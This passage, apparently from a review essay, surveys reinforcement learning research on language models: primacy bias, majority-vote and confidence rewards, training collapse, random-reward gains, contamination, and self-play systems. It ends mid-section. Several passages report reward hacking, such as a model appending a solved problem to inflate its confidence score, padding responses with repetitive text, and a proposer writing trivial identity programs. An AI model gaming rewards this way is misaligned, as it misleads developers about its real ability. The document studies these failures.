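Pretraining can also make new things harder to learn. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, study primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from a deliberately uneven dataset. The frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−1.2), so the most common digit made up about 41% of the images and the rarest about 3%. They then trained the network with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for naming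 the right digit.

Reinforcement learning eventually reduced the pretrained network's coverage whether the training images were mostly common digits, mostly rare digits or an even mixture. It did not reduce coverage when the network started from random weights. Training on rare digits at first widened the pretrained network's coverage, but the network later began to forget the common digits. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

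The random start worked for much the same reason as AlphaGo Zero's. A network that guesses evenly among ten digits is right 10% of the time, so it earns rewards from the beginning. It also has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts, so it has almost full coverage before it has learned anything. The experiment shows that pretraining can cause a network to stop trying some answers, but it does not suggest that language models would do better without pretraining.

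For language models, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far training had changed the network. If the changes are small enough, a simple approximation predicts their effect:

new scores ≈ old scores + (sensitivity of the scores to each weight × change in that weight)

The scores are the numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. The approximation assumes that each weight keeps the same influence throughout training and that the effects add up. For four public models trained with RLVR, the KL divergence between the real model and the approximation ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was 12.7 and 17.9. The researchers conclude that RLVR leaves the base model's internal representations almost unchanged, so problems that need different representations are slow to learn.

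The measurements show that these RLVR models stayed close to their starting points. The models may still have learned something new, since a small change in scores can alter the choice of a decisive token. The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven because the models differ in training data and training length.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained two 3-billion-parameter models on different subsets of the MATH training set. The hard subset contained problems on which an earlier RLVR run had ended with low but nonzero accuracy. The table shows pass@128 as a percentage.

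| Model and training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5, all problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5, easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5, hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.2, before training | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3.2, all problems | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.2, hard only | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

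In every comparison, training on hard problems preserved coverage better than training on all problems. But the models trained on hard problems beat the original model in only three of six comparisons, and by small margins. On MATH-500 the lead was one problem, and the researchers ran each configuration once.

A longer run gives better evidence that the model was learning to solve new problems. When the researchers extended Qwen's training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but pass@128 on problems the original model had failed kept rising. The model was learning to solve hard problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones. This would explain why ProRL's coverage grew most on unfamiliar puzzles, where the starting model had little to forget.

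Forgetting may depend on the training recipe. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model kept its ability on zoo problems even when all the reinforcement learning problems were about schools. They used a KL penalty, which Nguyen and colleagues did not, and trained for fewer steps. The zoo and school problems also need the same kind of reasoning, so practice on one may maintain ability on the other.

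### Where the experiments agree

The chess, arithmetic and primacy bias studies all find that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what pretraining covered well, but also brings some new successes on harder problems, where the model has useful knowledge but seldom produces a full solution. How much a model must learn in pretraining therefore depends on the problem and on the practice that follows. In the arithmetic experiments, a model could learn long solutions without having seen any in that subject, but it needed the basic knowledge and practice on problems it could sometimes solve.

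More pretraining probably speeds up reinforcement learning until the model has nearly mastered the problems, after which there is little left to gain. This may explain why the studies seem to disagree. In arithmetic, the best-prepared models gained less, while in chess, models with more pretraining improved faster. But the chess result comes from puzzles that even the strongest models often failed. On the easiest puzzles, strong chess models also improved slowly because they were already close to their maximum scores.

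Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning: how often the model produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each required step separately. If the model does well on both, training should mainly make existing solutions more reliable. If it knows the steps but almost never completes a solution, it first needs easier combinations of steps or some worked examples. If it lacks the steps, it has to learn them through more pretraining or fine-tuning. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that had mastered every step still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training.

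The order of the training stages may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to partly pretrained models and reports that this can widen the range of their outputs. According to Qu's summary, fine-tuning before reinforcement learning tended to narrow that range. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all their chess models before reinforcement learning, which may have contributed to the models' flat pass@16.

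### How far small models can speak for large ones

The basic mechanism of GRPO, including its need for occasional successes, should apply at any model size. The small experiments also show that a model can learn a combined step that pretraining never contained.

The numbers are much less likely to hold for large models. One percent of Qwen2.5's pretraining data would be 180 billion tokens, far more than exists on most specialised subjects, yet large models can answer questions on many of them. A large model's pretraining data also contains the same skill in many forms. The model may learn proportional reasoning from recipes, physics and accounting, while Zhang and colleagues' model had only a few templates to learn from. Large models may therefore need far less exposure to each new subject.

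Shen and colleagues warn against using their chess figures to predict results for language models. Chess has a tiny vocabulary and exact checks, and needs no knowledge of the world. Their mathematics experiment supports the general link between pretraining and first-attempt accuracy, but it did not test whether reinforcement learning made rare solutions common.

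## Whether a model can improve from its own signals without correct answers

Ordinary RLVR needs known answers, which nobody can supply for problems that people cannot solve. Several groups have therefore replaced the verifier with an intrinsic reward, which the model computes from its own outputs. In short runs, these rewards raised benchmark scores almost as much as known answers did. In longer runs, the gains usually reverse. For some models, even random rewards produce gains of a similar size.

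### Votes and confidence as rewards

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test problems themselves, without their answers. As Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, describe it, the model writes 64 responses to each problem, and the most common final answer serves as the label:

reward = 1 if the response gives the most common answer, otherwise 0

GRPO then trains on 32 of the responses as usual. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The method also raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The method helped less on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

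A model trained on its own majority vote, as in TTRL, can become more accurate than the original model's vote. He and colleagues report that the most common of 1,024 answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of problems, while the trained model was right 68.1% of the time with a single answer. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the scores match those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.) Zuo and colleagues explain that the votes become more accurate as the model improves, which gives it better labels to learn from.

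Some of the gain may simply come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used an average of 2,339 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 3,072. Afterwards it used 624. Many of the original responses probably hit the limit before reaching a final answer, so they couldn't be correct or provide a useful vote.

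Zuo and colleagues also suggest why training works when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the initial vote was right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the vote is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0, which they call a "Lucky Hit". But most rewards can be correct even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose that 10 of 64 responses share one wrong answer, 3 are right, and the other 51 give scattered wrong answers. Then 51 of the 64 rewards, or 80%, are correct, but training makes only the 10 responses that share the wrong answer more likely.

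Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards confidence instead of agreement. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely:

self-certainty = −(1/(T × V)) × Σ Σ ln(V × p)

Here T is the length of the response, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p is the probability of each possible token at each position. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a score of 0, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 2.1. GRPO uses these scores in place of the verifier's 0 or 1.

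The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training on the same 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

The most surprising result is the gain in programming, which the model had not practised. But in the same study, much of a gain can come from how the model presents its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, and it started so low because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Sullivan and Koller had measured the same base model at 61% on GSM8K using a more lenient method of extracting its answers.

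Another group rewarded low entropy, so that the model earns more when it spreads its probability over fewer tokens. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), the reward is

reward = −(1/T) × Σ H, where H = −Σ p ln p at each position

This raised scores on mathematics and science benchmarks in several model families. The largest gains were in Qwen's mathematics models, which had initially scored at or near zero because they followed the instructions poorly.

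### Training on a single problem

Rahman and colleagues got large gains from as few as 8 problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to one problem, which they copied to fill each batch. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when it was trained on 1,209 problems that included this one.

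Another problem from that set, which also worked well as the only training problem, asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, and the base model could already do everything before it. The stored answer is 12.8, but the cube root is about 12.7, which the base model gave in 58% of its attempts. The model can hardly have learned algebra or geometry from one slightly wrong number, yet its scores rose in every branch of mathematics on the benchmark.

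The model learned to give the stored answer to the sail problem almost every time within 100 training steps, but its average score on six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. After more than a million attempts, its reasoning about the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, while its solutions to test problems stayed readable. Wang and colleagues found that correcting the format of answers accounted for most of the improvement from some training problems and a large part of the improvement from the full set, although the sail problem brought gains beyond formatting. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

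Wang and colleagues also trained the model with no reward for answers, using only a term that increases entropy, and its MATH500 accuracy rose by 27.4 points. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits them with first noticing that training on entropy alone can help, though its own method lowers entropy. If a Qwen model's score rises whether training makes it more or less certain, the gain probably doesn't come from a signal that identifies correct answers.

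### Where intrinsic rewards lead

He and colleagues worked out what happens to a single problem when training on a majority vote continues. Let p be the total probability of responses that end in the most common answer. As in ordinary RLVR with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the weight of every rewarded response by e^(1/β), so a full step towards it changes p to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

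A real update goes only part of the way, but the voting and updating repeat. The theorem assumes that the most common answer stays the same and that every update makes some progress. Then p converges to 1, so every other answer's probability falls to zero. The responses that reach the winning answer keep the same relative probabilities as in the starting model, so the model doesn't learn a better way to reach it either.

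Suppose a full step doubles the weight of the most common answer. The table shows the correct answer's share on two problems. It starts at 40% on both, but the remaining 60% is split evenly between two wrong answers on the first problem and belongs to a single wrong answer on the second.

| Full steps | Correct answer, starting 40/30/30 | Correct answer, starting 40/60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
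| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.07% |

The model starts out equally good at both problems, and the outcomes differ only because its mistakes are scattered on one and concentrated on the other. A verifier would have made the correct answer more likely in both cases, because it adds information that the model's own answers do not contain. AlphaGo Zero's training also relied on its own network's judgments, but the rules of Go determined who won each game. A majority vote has no such outside check, because it depends only on the model's own answers.

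He and colleagues checked the theorem by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. For each problem, the answer that was most common at the start rose from between 7% and 15% of responses to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. They extend the analysis to show that confidence rewards also sharpen the model's initial distribution. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues note that Audrey Huang and colleagues had already analysed self-improvement as sharpening in 2024, with a framework for how many samples it needs.

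With fewer responses per vote, luck also matters. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong from cases where the most common answer in a sample differs from the model's most likely one. In the 40/60 case, the correct answer wins outright in 17% of eight-response votes but only about 4% of 64-response votes, because larger votes reduce the effect of luck without changing which answer the model is most likely to give.

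Several proposed methods try to make majority voting more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise relies more on ruling out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards all information except which answer won. Such changes can keep weak majorities from dominating, but they still rely on the model's own answers, so they can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with an outside tool, which can reject a wrong answer even when it is the most common one.

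The theorem considers one problem at a time, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 problems separately with a confidence reward, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22 it only became more certain. But when they trained it on problems where its most confident response was usually wrong, it began to solve two other problems. These were favourable cases, because they were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the earlier test. Still, this kind of transfer could explain how TTRL became more accurate than its own initial vote.

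### Rise, fall and the timing of collapse

In longer runs, He and colleagues found that scores rose at first and then fell. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, basing rewards on the majority vote among the model's responses in one run and on known answers in another. Early on, training with the majority vote matched or beat training with known answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the model's responses agreed with one another more and more while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied the temperature, batch settings, KL penalty and number of responses for five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination of settings for the majority vote, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

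The rewards failed in different ways. One used the probability of the model's whole response, which is a product of token probabilities and so favours short responses, and the model's answers became too brief. Entropy rewards average over tokens, so the model could increase its reward by adding predictable text, and it began to repeat itself. Performance declined more gradually with self-certainty and majority-vote rewards.

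Intuitor had already shown how a model can exploit such a reward. When a fixed copy of the base model scored the responses, the model being trained learned within about 100 steps to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model instead prevented the exploit in Xuandong Zhao and colleagues' runs.

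The timing of the collapse varied with both the model and the training settings, although He and colleagues conclude that it depends on the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, and not on engineering. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed stable throughout. When the researchers split each batch into many small updates, so that most updates relied on votes by an older version of the model, the model collapsed within 20 steps. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem, but remained stable for the whole run with eight. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more consistently, and so reinforces it faster.

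Surprisingly, Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant lasted longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. If this pattern held for much larger models, intrinsic rewards would become less useful as models improve, but the largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

### Small sets and a test of readiness

Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more did not. Training was also stable when He and colleagues used the 40 problems of a single competition, as TTRL does. They think a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. The KL divergence from the starting model supports this: it reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

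He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, every label was wrong, and the model gave those wrong answers more consistently. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. They present this as evidence that small training sets are safe, but it also means that a rising benchmark score doesn't show that the labels were correct.

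The researchers turned the timing of this collapse into a way to choose models for ordinary RLVR. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the first step of majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. By then, nearly all responses to each problem agree on a wrong answer, so nearly every response earns a 1 when it should earn a 0. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from later RLVR with known answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training did.

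The correlation comes from only seven models. In the fastest version of the test, three collapsed by step 22 and four lasted for 112 steps or more, so the correlation may reflect a difference between two kinds of model more than a fine scale of readiness. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no known answers, but by their own definition, deciding whether a reward is correct requires one, so a developer without answers would need another sign of the collapse.

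### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If wrong labels can raise scores, the reward may hardly matter. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on increasingly uninformative rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
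| it matches the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three quarters of the gain that rewards for correct answers did. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

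The effect mostly disappeared in Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL and single-example training on ten models, and found that both worked well on Qwen but often brought no gain on other models. These results partly conflict with the gains Zuo and colleagues report for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, and with Intuitor's reported success on Llama and OLMo. The studies used different settings, and TTRL trains on the test problems for many passes.

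Shao and colleagues point to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining. It writes Python code as a way of reasoning in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it can't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. But if both accuracies had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the overall score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, so something else must have contributed about half of the gain from the coin-toss reward.

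### How noise can raise a score

With a coin-toss reward, every response has the same expected advantage, so the updates should cancel out on average. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* (February 2026) attributes the remaining bias to GRPO's clipping. Suppose clipping leaves updates alone while a token's probability stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Above that range, rewards no longer raise the probability, but penalties still lower it. Below the range, penalties have no effect, but rewards still raise it. A token that starts at 5% can rise above its upper limit of 6%, but one that starts at 90% can't reach its limit of 108%, so clipping can only block penalties for it. On balance, clipping favors what the model already does most of the time, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

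A different explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, although the prompt often lacked the information needed to work out the answer. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% word for word and answered 2.4% correctly. On a benchmark from May 2025, after Qwen's release, Qwen completed no problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

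Mingqi Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily beyond what they took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. They conclude that uninformative rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise looks inside the network for a switch from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

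The audit leaves little doubt that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. The arithmetic test is less decisive about what caused the gains. Writing code may help a model organise a word problem, but it's unlikely to help it divide long decimals without running the code, so the code-writing habit that Shao and colleagues describe might not have produced gains on that test either.

Some of the gains also come from poor measurement of the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including those on random rewards, single-example training and confidence rewards. Most reported much lower starting scores than Qwen's official figures or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding irrelevant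 text to the prompt, without any training, could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with coin-toss rewards did.

It is still unclear why random rewards improve some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes an objection to each of the two main explanations. The clipping bias may be too small to matter, and random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes a model's entropy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of an OLMo-2 model trained on identical responses and random rewards but changed by different amounts, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned.

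In all these explanations, random rewards bring out something already in the model, as the sharpening view would predict. Informative rewards may do more, since rewarding correct answers worked better than random rewards on both AIME 2025 and the new arithmetic. But because random rewards also raise Qwen's scores on MATH-500, gains there are very weak evidence for any new reward. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a random reward as a control. The majority vote gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than the random reward.

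### Rewards that draw on something else

He and colleagues think that unsupervised training can go further if the reward comes from outside the model's confidence. One possible source is ordinary text, as in the self-supervised methods mentioned earlier. Reinforcement pre-training (RPT) rewards correct predictions of the next token, while RLP rewards reasoning that makes the true next token more likely:

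reward = ln(probability with reasoning) − ln(probability without reasoning)

If reasoning raises the true token's probability from 5% to 20%, the reward is about +1.4. If it instead makes the model confident in a different token, and the true token's probability drops from 5% to 1%, the reward is about −1.6. This method therefore penalizes confident mistakes, whereas Intuitor rewards them.

He and colleagues argue that such rewards can grow with the supply of text and are not limited by what the model knows. However, they did not train a model this way, so their study offers no experimental support for the approach. Silver and Sutton's objection to human data also still applies, because people wrote most of the text, and a passage can reward a model for predicting what its author wrote but not for finding something better.

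Another possible source is the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution. In 2024, Yuda Song and colleagues studied self-improvement in terms of this difference, which they called the generation–verification gap. In the earlier example, the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time. If the model checks each response separately and approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. Training then makes the correct answer more likely, even though it started in the minority. The signal fails if the model approves the common wrong answer as readily as the correct one.

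He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, in which it's much easier to check an expression than to find one. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote an expression, then used a separate prompt to judge whether it used the right numbers and reached the target. Both models became more accurate than with an entropy reward. Around step 200 the judgments got worse, apparently because the model was learning to write wrong expressions that passed its own checks, but they recovered while true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version succeeded with only one.

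This is better evidence than a rising score on MATH-500, because the puzzles have many solutions and the researchers tracked true accuracy throughout. But checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, which the model could probably do before training. He et al. class self-verification as an external reward, but the same network does the checking, so the reward is only as reliable as the model's arithmetic. Shafayat et al., who trained models on their own majority votes in 2025, had already warned of reward hacking. There is more room for it when a model grades its own proofs than when it checks arithmetic on four numbers.

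A program can check a model's solutions to some problems that have no stored answer. He and colleagues cite LADDER, which trains a model to find indefinite integrals. These can be very hard to work out, but a computer can test a proposed one by evaluating it numerically at sample points. A wrong integral fails this test even if the model is confident in it.

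## Language models that set and solve their own problems

A program that tests integrals or runs code can judge answers without a stored solution to compare them with, but someone still has to supply the problems. A model that has mastered its training problems learns nothing more from them, so several groups have trained language models to write new ones. The model acts as both a proposer, which sets a problem, and a solver, which attempts it, and both roles learn from the result. If the proposer kept finding problems slightly too hard for the solver, training could continue for as long as the computing power lasted, but most of these systems have stopped improving after a few rounds.

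### Rewarding a good problem

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to both propose and solve problems, using Python as the checker. Each problem involves a program, an input, and the resulting output. For example, a program might remove duplicates from a list and sort it, turning [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. When the proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs them to get the output and rejects programs that crash. The stored answer is therefore correct even if the proposer could not have worked it out.

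The solver's basic reward is the usual 1 or 0. To score the proposer, the solver attempts the new problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, then

proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Two later systems more directly reward problems of medium difficulty. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the proposer with 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble one another. SPICE (Bo Liu and colleagues, October 2025) uses exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v is the variance of the solver's results. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists both formulas.

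If the solver succeeds with probability p and each attempt is scored 1 or 0, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The table shows the consequences for a group of eight rollouts and for the three proposer rewards, assuming that the solver's observed success rate equals p.

| Solver's success rate | Variance | Groups of eight with both successes and failures | R-Zero reward | SPICE reward | Absolute Zero reward |
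|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

At a success rate of 50%, almost every group gives GRPO something to learn from, and the average size of the advantages is 1. At 10%, over two fifths of the groups give it nothing to learn from, and the average size of the advantages is only 0.6 even in very large groups. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to prefer 50%, citing a proof by Bae and colleagues that the expected improvement from training on a problem has a lower bound set by the variance of its rewards. For pass/fail rewards, that variance is highest at a success rate of 50%.

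Absolute Zero's formula gives the proposer more reward the less often the solver succeeds, but no reward if every attempt fails. A problem with a 1% success rate therefore usually gets no reward, because the solver is unlikely to succeed in a handful of attempts. With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is highest at a true success rate of about 26%. This preference for harder problems may help. A 50% success rate gives the strongest signal about the problem itself, but Suqin Yuan and colleagues found that training on problems with few or no successes was better for coverage.

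### What decides the right answer

R-Zero has no outside checker. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label, as in TTRL. In SPICE, the proposer reads a document from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the document. The solver then has to answer without seeing the document. Wenhao Yu and colleagues compared the three systems on five mathematics benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks. The last row shows General-Reasoner, a model trained on 232,000 questions from the web.

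| Training | Source of the right answer | Qwen3-4B average | Qwen3-8B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | solver's majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | text of a document | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | existing question set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Absolute Zero has the most reliable checker but the lowest score of the three, probably because it trains only on code and most of the benchmarks test something else. Small differences in this table mean little, because Wenhao Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the report on SPICE.

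The original reports describe larger gains on some tests. Andrew Zhao and colleagues found that practice on code problems raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15.2 points for one specialised in programming. On mathematics and programming combined, their model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Chengsong Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 points in general reasoning.

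These gains did not last long. R-Zero alternates between training the proposer and training the solver, and its developers report results after three rounds. When Chu and colleagues ran it again, scores peaked after the second round and then fell. Absolute Zero updates both roles together at every step. When Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) repeated its set-up in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, the solver got worse while the proposer's problems narrowed to a few patterns. SPICE can draw on more varied material, but Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of documents also limits how far the proposer can keep up with an improving solver.

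### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero and R-Zero describe their systems as learning from "zero data", meaning that nobody supplies problems or answers during this stage of training. Both systems start from models already pretrained on vast amounts of mathematics and code. A model with random weights could not write a valid Python program.

The starting model also affects how much is gained from the loop. In *Absolute Zero*, gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The programming model started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 requests each, giving them no examples. The models wrote clearly different kinds of request, which suggests that each drew on its own pretraining.

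R-Zero may depend on Qwen models. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied R-Zero to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average test score fell from 42.8% to 40.9%. Its AIME 2024 score also fell. Random rewards had also worked well on Qwen2.5 and poorly on Llama. The comparison by Wenhao Yu and colleagues did not include a random-reward control, which would have helped to show how much of the Qwen3 gains came from the invented problems.

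### Why the loops stall

R-Zero's majority-vote labels become less reliable on the problems for which its proposer is rewarded most. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers disagree with the majority. If those dissenting answers are all the same, the choice of label is close to random. Wrong labels can lead to the majority-vote collapse described earlier, and R-Zero also trains its proposer to produce problems whose labels are doubtful.

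Even without a proposer, repeatedly training a model on its own labels soon stops helping. Zhiyin Yu and colleagues show that one such method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, but further rounds added little or lowered it.

The problems also become less varied. Wenhao Yu and colleagues found that the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions dropped from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later rose, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and long texts contain more word pairs. The questions did get harder for a fixed model to answer, but the researchers attribute this mainly to their length, since the proposer had learned to lower the solver's success rate by making questions wordy.

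This kind of failure can occur even with a reliable checker. Running a program in Python confirms its output but doesn't show whether a model learns anything by predicting that output. Wei Liu and colleagues cite reports that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write programs that return their input unchanged, f(x) = x. The proposer should earn nothing for such a problem once the solver always gets it right, so the reward evidently does not control the proposer well enough.

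R-Few, by Wenhao Yu and colleagues, adds a little human data to R-Zero. The proposer sees up to five human-written questions before it writes a new one. The solver trains on questions it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time, including some of the human-written ones. With 5% of General-Reasoner's question set, or about 11,600 questions, the average score reached 50.7 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 56.7 for the larger one. The proposer's questions stayed about the same length and remained varied.

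R-Few does not show that self-play becomes stable with a few examples, because the solver also learns directly from the human questions. Its run was short as well, at 100 steps for the solver. Training the proposer accounts for less than half of the gain in mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 63.3, the full method 71.0, and a version with an untrained proposer 68.0. (The text of the paper gives a smaller loss, 1.9 points, than these tabulated scores imply.)

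Examples can keep the proposer close to human questions and also make its questions more varied. In the experiment by Zhiyin Yu and colleagues, the model with the most varied output wrote the equivalent of about 12 distinct kinds of request without examples. With a pool of 175 human-written instructions as a guide, the figure rose to 29, compared with 20 for the pool itself.

### Stepping stones to unsolved theorems

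Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, gave the proposer a more specific task. They started with 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each statement that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer had to write a related but easier one. A third role, the Guide, scored how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem was. The proposer's reward is a product:

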